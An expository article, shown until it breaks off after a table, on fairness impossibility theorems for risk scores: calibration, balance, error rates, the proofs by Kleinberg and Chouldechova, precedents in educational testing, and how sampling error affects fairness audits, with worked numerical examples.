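# Fairness impossibility theorems and finite samples: why an audit can fail to reject several incompatible fairness criteria at once

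## What do the competing definitions of a fair risk score require?

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to experience some outcome, such as being arrested again after release from jail, defaulting on a loan or having a disease. Judges, lenders and doctors use these scores when they decide whom to detain, lend to or treat. Because the same score is often used for people of different races or sexes, researchers have proposed statistical criteria for whether it treats the groups fairly. These criteria are separate requirements, though many sound like ways of saying that the score should work equally well for everyone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that three of them can all hold at once only in special cases.

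### Two groups, an outcome and a score

Each person belongs to one of two groups and either has or does not have a given outcome, such as a new arrest within two years. People who have the outcome (in this example, those who are arrested again) are called positives and the others negatives, whatever their scores. The score lies between 0 and 1, and its users read it as a probability.

Many users then turn the score into a decision, usually by giving one treatment to everyone whose score reaches a fixed cut-off and another to everyone below it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes this practice and distinguishes the score from the true risk, which is the probability of the outcome among people with the same visible attributes. The score only approximates the true risk, sometimes badly.

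An invented example shows what each criterion requires. Suppose a score has only two values, 0.6 and 0.1, and a score of 0.6 gets the label "high risk". A hundred people in each group receive it.

| | Group 1, has outcome | Group 1, does not | Group 2, has outcome | Group 2, does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.6 (high risk) | 36 | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| Score 0.1 (low risk) | 4 | 36 | 8 | 72 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

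The base rate, the share of a group's members who have the outcome, is 40 percent in group 1 and 20 percent in group 2, a base-rate gap of 20 percentage points. The four inner cells for a group form its confusion matrix. Group 1 has 36 true positives, 24 false positives (negatives with a high-risk label), 4 false negatives (positives with a low-risk label) and 36 true negatives.

### Calibration and positive predictive value

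Calibration within groups requires that, in both groups and for every score v, a fraction v of the people who receive that score have the outcome. The invented score meets this requirement. Among people who score 0.6, the outcome occurs for 36 of 60 in group 1 and 12 of 20 in group 2, or 60 percent in each. Among those who score 0.1, it occurs for 4 of 40 in group 1 and 8 of 80 in group 2, or 10 percent in each.

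The argument for calibration is that it makes a score mean the same thing for everybody. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a 0.6 stood for a higher actual rate in one group than in the other, a judge would have a clear incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden goes further and holds that calibration is the only one of the statistical criteria that fairness requires, since without it the same score would be different evidence about different people.

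Calibration has critics too. Lily Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups, and that a score calibrated for men and women may well be miscalibrated for some other division of the same people; only a perfectly accurate score is calibrated for every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider calibration generally desirable but a weak guarantee of equity. For example, a bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

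For a yes-or-no label, the measure corresponding to calibration is positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high risk who have the outcome. In the example it is 60 percent in both groups. Equal positive predictive values, which some researchers call "predictive parity", appeal for the same reason as calibration, because the label then carries the same information about everyone who receives it. With more than two scores, calibration does not ensure equal positive predictive values. If most high-risk people in group 1 score 0.9 and most in group 2 score 0.6, the label indicates a higher risk in group 1 even though every score is calibrated.

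### Balance and equal error rates

Balance for the negative class requires that the negatives in both groups have the same average score, and balance for the positive class requires the same for the positives. The invented score meets neither requirement. Group 1's negatives, of whom 24 scored 0.6 and 36 scored 0.1, average 0.30, while group 2's negatives average 0.15. The positives average 0.55 in group 1 and 0.40 in group 2.

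These two conditions are based on what people go on to do. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that if two people behave alike, the procedure should treat them comparably, whichever group they come from. The negatives in group 1 "have done nothing to warrant" an average score twice that of the negatives in group 2.

If the score is replaced with a label of 1 for high risk and 0 for low risk, the average among the negatives becomes the false positive rate, the share of negatives labelled high risk. That rate is 24 out of 60 (40 percent) in group 1 and 8 out of 80 (10 percent) in group 2. The false negative rate, the share of positives labelled low risk, is 4 out of 40 (10 percent) in group 1 and 8 out of 20 (40 percent) in group 2. A label has equal error rates, also called equalized odds, if each rate is the same in both groups. In the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict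 reoffending, the critics cited unequal error rates and the defenders cited calibration.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have the trait, but the standard denominator is the people who in fact lack it. In the example, the entry's definition removes the disparity between the groups, because false positives are 24 of the 60 people labelled high risk in one group and 8 of the 20 in the other, or 40 percent in both. This share is one minus the positive predictive value.

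Defenders of equal error rates often appeal to equal care. A person who would not have reoffended but is jailed because of a wrong label is harmed by the mistake, and in the example group 1's negatives are wrongly labelled at four times the rate of group 2's. An excess of false positives looks unfair if the label leads to detention, but much less so if it leads to a place on a helpful programme. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, looks instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which is 24 to 4 in group 1 and 8 to 8 in group 2. Such a difference may mean that somebody weighed the two kinds of mistake differently for the two groups. Hellman treats it as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfair in itself, because the ratio also depends on the base rates.

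Corbett-Davies and Goel are more sceptical of equalising error rates. They argue that when the distribution of true risk differs between groups, a score that captures each person's risk accurately will normally produce different error rates. To equalise the rates, a designer often has to label low-risk members of one group as high risk, or high-risk members of the other as low risk, and this can harm people in both groups.

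Another criterion, statistical parity, requires that the same share of each group receive the label, regardless of outcome. In the example, 60 percent of one group receives the label but only 20 percent of the other does, which is far from parity. Kleinberg and colleagues set this criterion aside because they consider it often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment.

### Estimates and tests

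The table gave the facts about two hundred people. An auditor wants to know about a population, meaning everyone to whom the court or bank applies the score, but usually sees only a sample of it. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) notes that large samples can be expensive because outside auditors may have to run surveys, buy data or pay for access to the model.

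Suppose that the percentages in the table hold in a large population. The true false positive rates are then 40 percent for group 1 and 10 percent for group 2, a gap of 30 points. An auditor who does not know these population values examines 50 people from each group, including 30 negatives from group 1 and 40 from group 2. Nine of the 30 and six of the 40 carry the high-risk label, so the auditor's sample estimates are 30 and 15 percent, a gap of 15 points. The estimated gap is half the true gap even though the auditor has made no mistake, because estimates vary from sample to sample, and another 100 people could have given a different figure.

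The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample. For a share p among n people it is √(p(1 − p)/n), and for the difference between two independent shares it is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Here it is √(0.30 × 0.70/30 + 0.15 × 0.85/40), or about 10 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −5 to 35 points, though the formula is a fairly rough approximation in samples this small. If the auditor repeated the audit many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true gap. The 95 percent describes the method, not any single interval. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain it is that an interval contains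 the true value.

A hypothesis test uses the same data to decide whether to reject a claim, called the null hypothesis. Here the claim is that the two false positive rates are equal. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the P value as the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the observed one if the hypothesis and every other assumption behind the test were correct. Before seeing the data, the auditor chooses a significance level, usually 0.05, and rejects the hypothesis if the P value is at or below that level. In the example the P value is about 0.14, so the auditor fails to reject equality.

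An auditor can test against a tolerance, the largest gap they consider acceptable, instead of testing for exact equality. In Singh and colleagues' test, the null hypothesis is that the gap is no greater than this tolerance. One way to choose the tolerance is to look at the disparity in existing practice. The tolerance is a judgement about what matters, so a larger sample does not change it.

Greenland and colleagues stress that a large P value shows only that the data are not unusual under the tested hypothesis, and that the same data would not be unusual under many other hypotheses either. In the example, the P value is about 0.14 whether the auditor tests the hypothesis of no gap or the hypothesis of the true gap of 30 points, because the estimate of 15 lies exactly halfway between 0 and 30. The data therefore give no reason to prefer equality to the actual disparity.

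How often a test goes wrong in this way depends on its power, the probability that it rejects a hypothesis that is false by a stated amount. With 30 and 40 negatives and true rates of 40 and 10 percent, the power is about 84 percent, slightly above the 80 percent that Singh and colleagues give as an example target, so our auditor was unlucky. But if the true rates were 25 and 15 percent, the same test would detect the ten-point gap only about 18 percent of the time.

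### Estimation risk

Estimation risk is the chance and consequences of error from using estimates based on limited data in place of population quantities. An auditor who clears the invented score based on that sample makes such an error, which harms group 1's negatives.

The idea of risk as an expected cost goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who defined the risk of a decision procedure in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) as the expected loss from wrong final decisions plus the expected cost of collecting the observations. Harold Freeman's entry "Abraham Wald" in the *International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences* (2008) traces the risk function to a 1939 paper in which Wald brought estimation and hypothesis testing into one framework. The phrase "estimation risk" was in use in finance by 1971, when *Estimation Risk in the Portfolio Selection Model* appeared. The concern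 was that investors choose a portfolio as if they knew the distribution of returns, when they have only estimated it from past data. Klein and Bawa (1975), in *The Effect of Estimation Risk on Optimal Portfolio Choice under Uncertainty*, described this as the traditional approach and said it neglects estimation risk. Asset-pricing researchers also use the term for investors' own uncertainty about the parameters of returns, as in *Estimation Risk, Market Efficiency, and the Predictability of Returns*.

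Fairness researchers seem to use the term "estimation risk" rarely, although they know the problem well. One exception comes from finance, where Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, present their fairness tests as a way "to account for estimation risk". Elsewhere the usual terms are "uncertainty", "estimation error" and "sampling variability". *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes fairness metrics as noisy estimates that people ordinarily report as single numbers. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, come closest to Wald's sense of risk because they consider the consequences of both kinds of error. A company that reacts to a chance gap wastes effort and may make its model less accurate, while one that dismisses a real gap leaves the harm in place.

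Hurlin and colleagues note that anyone who knew the full joint distribution of decisions, outcomes and group membership could tell for certain whether a model meets a given definition of fairness, but they had only samples of borrowers. They tested credit-scoring models for gender discrimination, and most of the models that did not use gender came out as fair on every definition they considered. Those definitions include statistical parity and equal error rates, which cannot both hold for a model with any predictive value if men and women default at different rates.

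Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration and the two balance conditions cannot all hold in a population where base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect. Here too, an auditor who tests all three on a sample from that population may fail to reject any of them.

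## What did Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove, and why is it true?

The theorem applies to any method of assigning risk scores to two groups, whether the scores come from an algorithm or a human official. Its proof uses little more than averages and two linear equations. Other researchers reached similar results for yes-or-no decisions at about the same time, and psychologists who studied school and employment tests had found closely related results in the 1970s.

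### The model and the theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues represent what a decision-maker can see about a person as a list of facts, such as age, current charge and number of earlier arrests. They call this list a feature vector and write it σ. People with the same feature vector can turn out differently, but nobody can tell them apart in advance. A share p_σ of the people with feature vector σ are positives, and the model assumes these shares are known.

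The two groups differ in how common each feature vector is among their members. Once σ is fixed, group membership adds no information, because p_σ is the same for both groups. This assumption does not limit the theorem, because if a record predicts rearrest differently for men and for women, the modeller can split it into two feature vectors, one that only men have and one that only women have. The theorem therefore also covers scores that explicitly use group membership.

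A risk assignment sorts people into bins according to their feature vectors and gives each bin a score. It may randomly split people with the same feature vector among several bins. A yes-or-no label is a risk assignment with two bins.

Now suppose that some risk assignment satisfies calibration within groups, balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class. According to the theorem, one of two things must then be true. Either the groups have equal base rates, or the features allow perfect prediction, which means that every p_σ is 0 or 1. (Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately.)

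A suitable score exists in each of these exceptional cases. With perfect prediction, the designer gives 1 to every positive and 0 to every negative. With equal base rates, the designer can put everyone in a single bin and use the common base rate as the score, although this score does not tell people apart.

Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but do not guarantee that a score satisfies them. Suppose half of each group are positives, and a score predicts perfectly in the first group but gives everyone in the second 0.5. The score is calibrated in both groups, but the average score among positives is 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second.

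Outside the exceptional cases, no score satisfies all the criteria together, however much effort or data goes into it. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, warn that people commonly misread impossibility theorems to mean that the criteria are very hard to satisfy together or that designers rarely manage it. The theorem doesn't establish which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. They conclude that, outside those cases, any set of risk scores is open to a natural complaint of bias.

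### A calibrated score that fails both balance conditions

An invented example in which everyone scores either 0.7 or 0.2 shows the conflict. Group A has a base rate of 50 percent, and 60 percent of its members score 0.7. Group B has a base rate of 40 percent, and 40 percent of its members score 0.7. The counts below are for a thousand people in each group.

| | Group A, has outcome | Group A, does not | Group B, has outcome | Group B, does not |
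|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.7 | 420 | 180 | 280 | 120 |
| Score 0.2 | 80 | 320 | 120 | 480 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 400 | 600 |

The score is calibrated. In each group, 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome (420 of 600 in group A and 280 of 400 in group B), and 20 percent of those who score 0.2 have it.

Group A nevertheless has a higher average score than group B among both positives and negatives. Group A's positives average (420 × 0.7 + 80 × 0.2)/500 = 0.62, while group B's average (280 × 0.7 + 120 × 0.2)/400 = 0.55. The negatives average 0.38 in group A and 0.30 in group B.

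If a court treats 0.7 as "high risk", the error rates also differ. The false positive rate is 36 percent in group A (180 of 500) and 20 percent in group B (120 of 600), so a negative in group A is nearly twice as likely to be labeled high risk as a negative in group B. The false negative rate is 16 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B, so a positive in group B is nearly twice as likely not to be labeled high risk as a positive in group A.

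### The proof

Calibration requires that if n members of a group are in a bin with score v, then v × n of them are positives. Their scores also add up to v × n. Adding up the bins, the group's total score equals its number of positives. In group A the scores sum to 600 × 0.7 + 400 × 0.2 = 500, and there are 500 positives. In group B the scores sum to 400.

The same total can be divided by outcome instead of by bin. Let a group have N members, of whom μ are positives, and let x be the average score of its negatives and y the average score of its positives. The negatives contribute (N − μ)x to the total and the positives contribute μy, so

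(N − μ)x + μy = μ.

Dividing by N removes the size of the group and leaves the base rate p = μ/N:

(1 − p)x + py = p.

This equation gives a straight line when y is plotted against x, and a calibrated score must put each group's averages on that group's own line. Group A's line is 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, and its averages, x = 0.38 and y = 0.62, satisfy it. Group B's line is 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4, and its averages, x = 0.30 and y = 0.55, satisfy it.

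The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so both groups must sit at the point where the two lines cross. Group A's equation simplifies to y = 1 − x. Substituting this into group B's equation gives 0.6x + 0.4 − 0.4x = 0.4, so x = 0 and y = 1.

The same thing happens with any two unequal base rates. The equation can be rearranged as x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). This line always passes through the point x = 0, y = 1, and the base rate p affects only its slope, through the odds of the outcome, p/(1 − p). Two lines with different slopes can meet only once, so they meet only at that point. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and the groups can meet anywhere along them.

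The last step is to show that x = 0 and y = 1 mean perfect prediction. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the negatives can average 0 only if they all score 0, and the positives can average 1 only if they all score 1. If some positives and negatives shared a feature vector, they would get the same mixture of scores, because a risk assignment depends only on the feature vector. That is impossible when every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1, so every p_σ is 0 or 1.

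Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive the result from the law of total expectation, which amounts to subtracting one group's equation from the other's. With x and y common to both groups, the subtraction gives

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B)(y − x).

If the base rates differ, we can divide by p_A − p_B to get y − x = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, y must be 1 and x must be 0. The argument requires each group to contain both positives and negatives, because otherwise one of the averages would not exist.

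The result is easier to understand if the equation is written as (N − μ)x = μ(1 − y). A perfect score would give every negative 0 and every positive 1, so the left side is the total by which the score overstates the negatives' risk, and the right side is the total by which it understates the positives' risk. Calibration makes these two totals equal within each group. In the example, both are 190 in group A and 180 in group B. Balance requires the average overstatement per negative to be the same in both groups, and also the average understatement per positive. Unless both averages are zero, calibration and balance can hold together only if the groups have the same ratio of positives to negatives. In the example, the ratio is one to one in group A and two to three in group B.

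A designer who insists on balance will lose calibration. Suppose a redesigned score, based on better information about group A, gives 0.7 to 70 percent of the positives and 20 percent of the negatives in both groups, and 0.2 to everyone else. The positives now average 0.55 and the negatives 0.30 in each group. Nothing has changed for group B. But in group A, 350 positives and 100 negatives now score 0.7, so 78 percent of the people with this score have the outcome, not 70 percent. Among those who score 0.2, 27 percent have it. A high score is equally strong evidence in both groups, since positives are 3.5 times as likely as negatives to receive it. But because the outcome was already more common in group A, the same evidence implies a higher probability there.

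Statistical parity, which for a score means equal averages across whole groups, conflicts with calibration more directly. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different averages. Statistical parity can coexist with the two balance conditions, since a score of 0.5 for everybody satisfies all three whatever the base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the conflict when they say that parity is inconsistent with balance whenever base rates differ. Matsui Smola and Smola give a more exact result for stricter versions of these criteria, which compare whole distributions of scores instead of averages. They show that when base rates differ, only a score that carries no information about the outcome can satisfy both parity and balance.

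### The version for yes-or-no decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues note that researchers at the company behind COMPAS had already reported that symmetric error rates are typically hard to achieve in practice when base rates differ substantially. Working independently, Chouldechova (2016) explained why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, using a formula that connects four quantities in a single group: the base rate p, the positive predictive value (PPV), the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR).

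FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. A group of N people contains pN actual positives, and a share 1 − FNR of them are labeled positive, which gives pN(1 − FNR) true positives. By the definition of positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Multiplying this ratio by the number of true positives gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N actual negatives gives the false positive rate.

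For group A in the example, the formula gives 1 × 3/7 × 0.84 = 0.36. For group B it gives 2/3 × 3/7 × 0.70 = 0.20. Both figures match the table.

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, the last two factors in the formula are the same for both, and their false positive rates must be proportional to the odds p/(1 − p). Chouldechova applied this to the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, where 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, giving odds of 1.04 and 0.64. A label with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. A designer could shrink that disparity by letting the false negative rates differ, but could not equalize both error rates while keeping the predictive values equal.

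Chouldechova's result has an exception that the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues lacks. As Patty and Penn note, the conflict disappears if the label never produces a false positive. For example, suppose a label flags 60 percent of the positives in each group and none of the negatives. Both groups then have a positive predictive value of 100 percent, a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 40 percent, even though their base rates differ and the label misses many positives.

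The label is an exception to the theorem because equal positive predictive values require equal outcome rates only among people labelled high risk, whereas calibration also requires them among people labelled low risk. With the base rates of the example, 29 percent of the people labelled low risk in group A would have the outcome, compared with 21 percent in group B. Chouldechova's 2016 version rules out this exception by requiring a predictive value strictly between 0 and 1. The exception matters little in practice, since a tool for predicting reoffending that never flags the wrong person is almost as unrealistic as a perfect one.

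That version also wrongly claimed that calibration ensures equal positive predictive values for any high-risk label made from the score. Chouldechova (2017) dropped the claim in a revision with the same title, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. The formula is unaffected because it starts from the label's predictive value.

### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

Many courts and lenders use both a score and a label derived from it, so a designer might ask for calibration of the score and equal error rates of the label. Both are sometimes possible together. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) gives an example with base rates of 80 and 20 percent. The first group has 40 positives and 10 negatives. All the positives and two of the negatives score 40/42, or about 0.95, and the other negatives score 0. The second group has 10 positives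 and 40 negatives. All the positives and eight of the negatives score 10/18, or about 0.56, and the other negatives score 0.

Every score here equals the share of its recipients who have the outcome, so the score is calibrated. If everyone above 0.5 counts as high risk, the false positive rate is 20 percent in both groups (2 of 10 and 8 of 40) and the false negative rate is zero in both. The theorem still holds because the average scores differ between the groups, at 0.95 and 0.56 for positives and 0.19 and 0.11 for negatives. Chouldechova's formula holds too, since the positive predictive values differ, at 95 and 56 percent.

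Reich and Vijaykumar deliberately develop this approach in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). They note that the impossibility results apply when a single output must meet both kinds of condition, and they avoid the contradiction by requiring the score to be calibrated and the classification made from it to have equal error rates.

How often such combinations are possible depends on the distribution of scores. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* considers suitably calibrated models in which the higher a score is, the more common it is in one group relative to the other. When outcome rates differ between the groups, this pattern guarantees unequal error rates and unequal predictive values. The blog post's example lacks the pattern because a score of 0 occurs in both groups, 0.56 only in the second, and 0.95 only in the first.

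Many audits check calibration on the score and error rates on the label. Both checks can come out well, even in a population with unequal base rates. The results are contradictory only if average scores among positives and among negatives also appear equal across groups, or if the label also appears to have equal positive predictive values.

Some scores are not probabilities. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, so a score of 7 cannot equal the share of people with that score who reoffend. Chouldechova's definition of calibration requires only that each score correspond to the same outcome rate in both groups. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a theorem that covers such scores. They replace equal average scores with the stronger requirement that positives have the same score distribution in both groups, and that negatives do too. If base rates differ, this requirement and Chouldechova's calibration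 can both hold only when the outcome rate at every score is 0 or 1.

### A weaker form of calibration

The proof uses calibration only once, to show that a group's average score equals its base rate. Calibration at each score is a much stronger requirement, which raises the question of whether a weaker substitute could be compatible with balance.

Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, tested a candidate fairness criterion called base rate tracking. It requires the average score minus the base rate to be the same in both groups, so that average scores differ between groups only as much as the base rates do. Scores may overstate everyone's risk, as long as the average overstatement is the same in both groups.

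Their illustration has two groups of three people, in which two members of the first group and one member of the second have the outcome. If everyone in the first group scores 5/6 and everyone in the second scores 1/2, each group's average score exceeds its base rate (2/3 and 1/3, respectively) by 1/6. So base rate tracking holds, though the score is not calibrated in either group. The balance conditions fail because positives average 5/6 in the first group and 1/2 in the second.

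Stewart and colleagues prove that base rate tracking and the two balance conditions can hold together only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In the notation above, let c be the common difference between average score and base rate. Each group's equation becomes (1 − p)x + py = p + c. Subtracting one equation from the other removes c and again leaves p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B)(y − x), so the same conclusion follows.

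This result is meaningfully stronger than the original. Calibration requires a kind of accuracy as well as equal treatment, so a critic could blame the original conflict on the accuracy requirement. Base rate tracking only compares the groups with each other, and the conflict remains.

The manuscript also states that the result still holds with the ratio of the average score to the base rate in place of their difference. This claim has a counterexample as stated. If every positive gets a score of 0.5 and every negative gets 0, the average score is half the base rate in each group, and both balance conditions hold. Yet the base rates may differ, and the score is not perfect in the manuscript's sense, which requires a 1 for every positive. As with Chouldechova's formula, the exception arises because the negatives are assigned no risk. The main theorem uses the difference and does not have this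 gap.

### Precedents in educational testing

Similar conflicts had come up two generations earlier. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed employment discrimination by race and sex, American researchers began to ask whether hiring and college admissions tests were fair to Black applicants. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces how this work produced many of the fairness criteria that computer scientists later rediscovered.

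Anne Cleary proposed in the 1960s that a test is biased against a group if a single prediction line used for all groups consistently underpredicts that group's results. Her definition is a forerunner of calibration. In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that a test could meet Cleary's definition of fairness and still select too few members of a group relative to the number who would succeed. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group, and recognised that his definition and Cleary's would always conflict.

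Richard Darlington made the conflict precise in the same year by expressing the definitions as correlations. Let g be the correlation between group membership and later performance, and let r be the correlation between test score and later performance. Cleary's definition requires the correlation between group membership and test score to be g/r, and Thorndike's requires it to be g. Darlington also considered g × r, which follows if group membership affects the score only through performance. With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the three values are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

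These values agree only if r = 1, meaning that the test predicts perfectly, or if g = 0, meaning that performance is uncorrelated with group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the first and last of Darlington's criteria are equivalent to modern conditions on calibration and error rates when all the variables follow a joint normal distribution. Although the basic discovery was not new, the 2016 theorem goes beyond Darlington's result because it deals directly with yes-or-no outcomes and does not need the normality assumption.

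In *Bias in Selection*, Cole compared six definitions of fair selection and found that they gave quite different answers in many situations. She observed that selecting people by predicted performance, as Cleary's definition recommends, can penalise a group simply because the test predicts its members' performance poorly. She proposed that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group, which is the same as equal false negative rates.

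In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick rejected what is now called equalized odds, partly because they believed it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this is an error. As the redesigned score above shows, a label can have equal error rates in groups with different base rates if its predictive values are allowed to differ.

Research on such criteria largely stopped after 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to the lack of an agreed way to choose among competing definitions, and several of the researchers involved had concluded that the choice depended on values that statistics could not supply.

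Government agencies that used tests still had to decide whether the tests were fair, often with few minority applicants to examine. Lewis (1979) studied this problem at the US Federal Aviation Administration, which selected and trained air traffic controllers. In *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, Lewis worried that sampling error alone could make a fair test look unfair. Lewis simulated 100 samples of 1,000 applicants and randomly assigned 100 people in each sample to a "minority", so that both groups came from the same population. Among other things, Lewis compared the share of successful people in each group whom the test would have selected. The ratio of the majority's share to the minority's averaged 1.00, as it should, but ranged from 0.86 to 1.20.

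## Does the theorem speak of populations, of samples, or of both?

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns a given collection of people whose outcome rates the designer knows, and it involves no sampling error of the kind that Lewis simulated. The arithmetic behind it applies more generally, to any set of people with scores and outcomes, including the few dozen cases in an auditor's file.

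### What the theorem assumes

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that p_σ, the share of positives among people with feature vector σ, "is known to the procedure" that assigns scores. They acknowledge in a footnote that the case of unknown values is important, but add that the theorem's limits are only stronger for holding even when the values are known. This is right for designers, because if someone who knows every p_σ cannot build a score that meets all three conditions, someone who has to guess cannot either. The conditions are still incompatible when an auditor doesn't know the true rates, but the auditor may be unable to tell which one fails.

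The definition of calibration also uses expected numbers. In a bin with score v, the expected number of positives from each group must be v times the expected number of people from that group. The randomness comes from the scoring rule, not from sampling people, because the rule may randomly split people with the same feature vector among several bins. Suppose 100 people share a feature vector, 70 of them are positives, and the rule sends a random half of the 100 to one bin. That bin might receive 32 positives one time and 38 another, and the definition uses the average, 35. If the rule sends everyone with the same feature vector to the same bin, the expected numbers are ordinary counts.

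The rest of the proof also uses counts of actual people. Kleinberg and colleagues take the values as given, "regardless of where they came from", so the people could be all the borrowers in a country or the 40 in an auditor's file.

Small collections raise two complications. First, both groups have the same p_σ in the model, but their shares in a real file will rarely match exactly. Splitting each feature vector by group, as described above, solves this.

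Another complication arises if the records are so detailed that no two people share a feature vector. Every p_σ is then 0 or 1, because the one person with that vector either is or is not a positive. Perfect prediction in the theorem's sense is then possible, which is one of the theorem's exceptions. But only someone who already knew the outcomes could use this exception, because knowing p_σ in such a file means knowing each person's outcome, rather than a rate as in a large population with many people for each feature vector.

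### The gap identity

Matsui Smola and Smola derived an equation, called the gap identity here, that avoids this difficulty because it refers to the errors of the actual score rather than to what somebody could in principle predict. It applies whether or not the score is calibrated or balanced.

As before, let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its negatives and y the average score of its positives, with a subscript for the group. Three further quantities measure how far the score departs from the criteria:

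- c = p minus the group's average score, which is the group's average calibration error
- D₁ = y_A − y_B, the positive-class imbalance
- D₀ = x_A − x_B, the negative-class imbalance

By the law of total expectation, a group's average score is the average of its two class averages, weighted by the size of each class. For group A this gives

p_A − c_A = p_A y_A + (1 − p_A) x_A.

The same equation holds for group B. Writing B's class averages as y_A − D₁ and x_A − D₀ turns it into

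p_B − c_B = p_B (y_A − D₁) + (1 − p_B)(x_A − D₀).

Subtracting the second equation from the first and collecting terms gives the identity:

(p_A − p_B) × [(1 − y_A) + x_A] = (c_A − c_B) + p_B D₁ + (1 − p_B) D₀.

The bracket on the left adds the average amount by which the score understates risk for positives in group A to the average amount by which it overstates risk for negatives in that group. The left side is this sum multiplied by the base-rate gap. The right side adds the difference in calibration error and the two imbalances, with each imbalance weighted by its class's share of group B.

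In the example with scores of 0.7 and 0.2, the base rate is 50 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B. Group A's positives have an average score of 0.62 and its negatives 0.38. The errors are therefore 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 for positives and 0.38 for negatives, and the left side is 0.10 × 0.76 = 0.076. The calibration term on the right side is zero because the score is calibrated. The groups' average scores differ by 0.07 for positives and 0.08 for negatives, so the right side is 0.4 × 0.07 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.076. If the groups swap roles, with B's errors on the left and A's base rate on the right, both sides equal 0.075.

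The theorem follows from the identity. If a score is calibrated and balanced, the right side is zero, so either the base rates are equal or both errors are zero. The identity contains only the difference between the two calibration errors, so it also covers Stewart and colleagues' base rate tracking.

The calibration term involves only group averages, so it can be zero even when the score is not calibrated. Suppose half of a group scores 0.9 and has the outcome 70 percent of the time, while the other half scores 0 and has it 20 percent of the time. The average score and the base rate are both 0.45, although neither score matches its outcome rate. The terms on the right can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the identity fixes their sum but not the size of each. The next section covers how large the violations must be.

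### The same arithmetic in a sample

The derivation does not require a large population. For a list of people, the law of total expectation only means that a total stays the same when it is added up in two parts. The identity therefore holds exactly for the rows of any data set that contains positives and negatives from both groups. Matsui Smola and Smola make a similar remark about a related bound. No data point in their experiments broke the bound, but they don't count this as evidence for their theorem, because the bound holds by algebra on any set of rows.

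Suppose an auditor draws 50 people from each group in the example. In group A, 20 positives and 10 negatives score 0.7, and 3 positives and 17 negatives score 0.2. In group B, 15 positives and 5 negatives score 0.7, and 6 positives and 24 negatives score 0.2. The sample base rates are 46 and 42 percent, so the gap is 4 percentage points instead of 10. The table shows the terms of the identity for this sample, the population it came from, the redesigned score that satisfied both balance conditions, and a second, luckier sample.

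| | Base-rate gap × errors in A | Difference in calibration error | Weighted positive-class imbalance | Weighted negative-class imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score, population | 0.076 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.048 |
| Redesigned score, population | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| Original score, sample of 50 per group | 0.030 | −0.060 | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| Original score, lucky sample of 20 per group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

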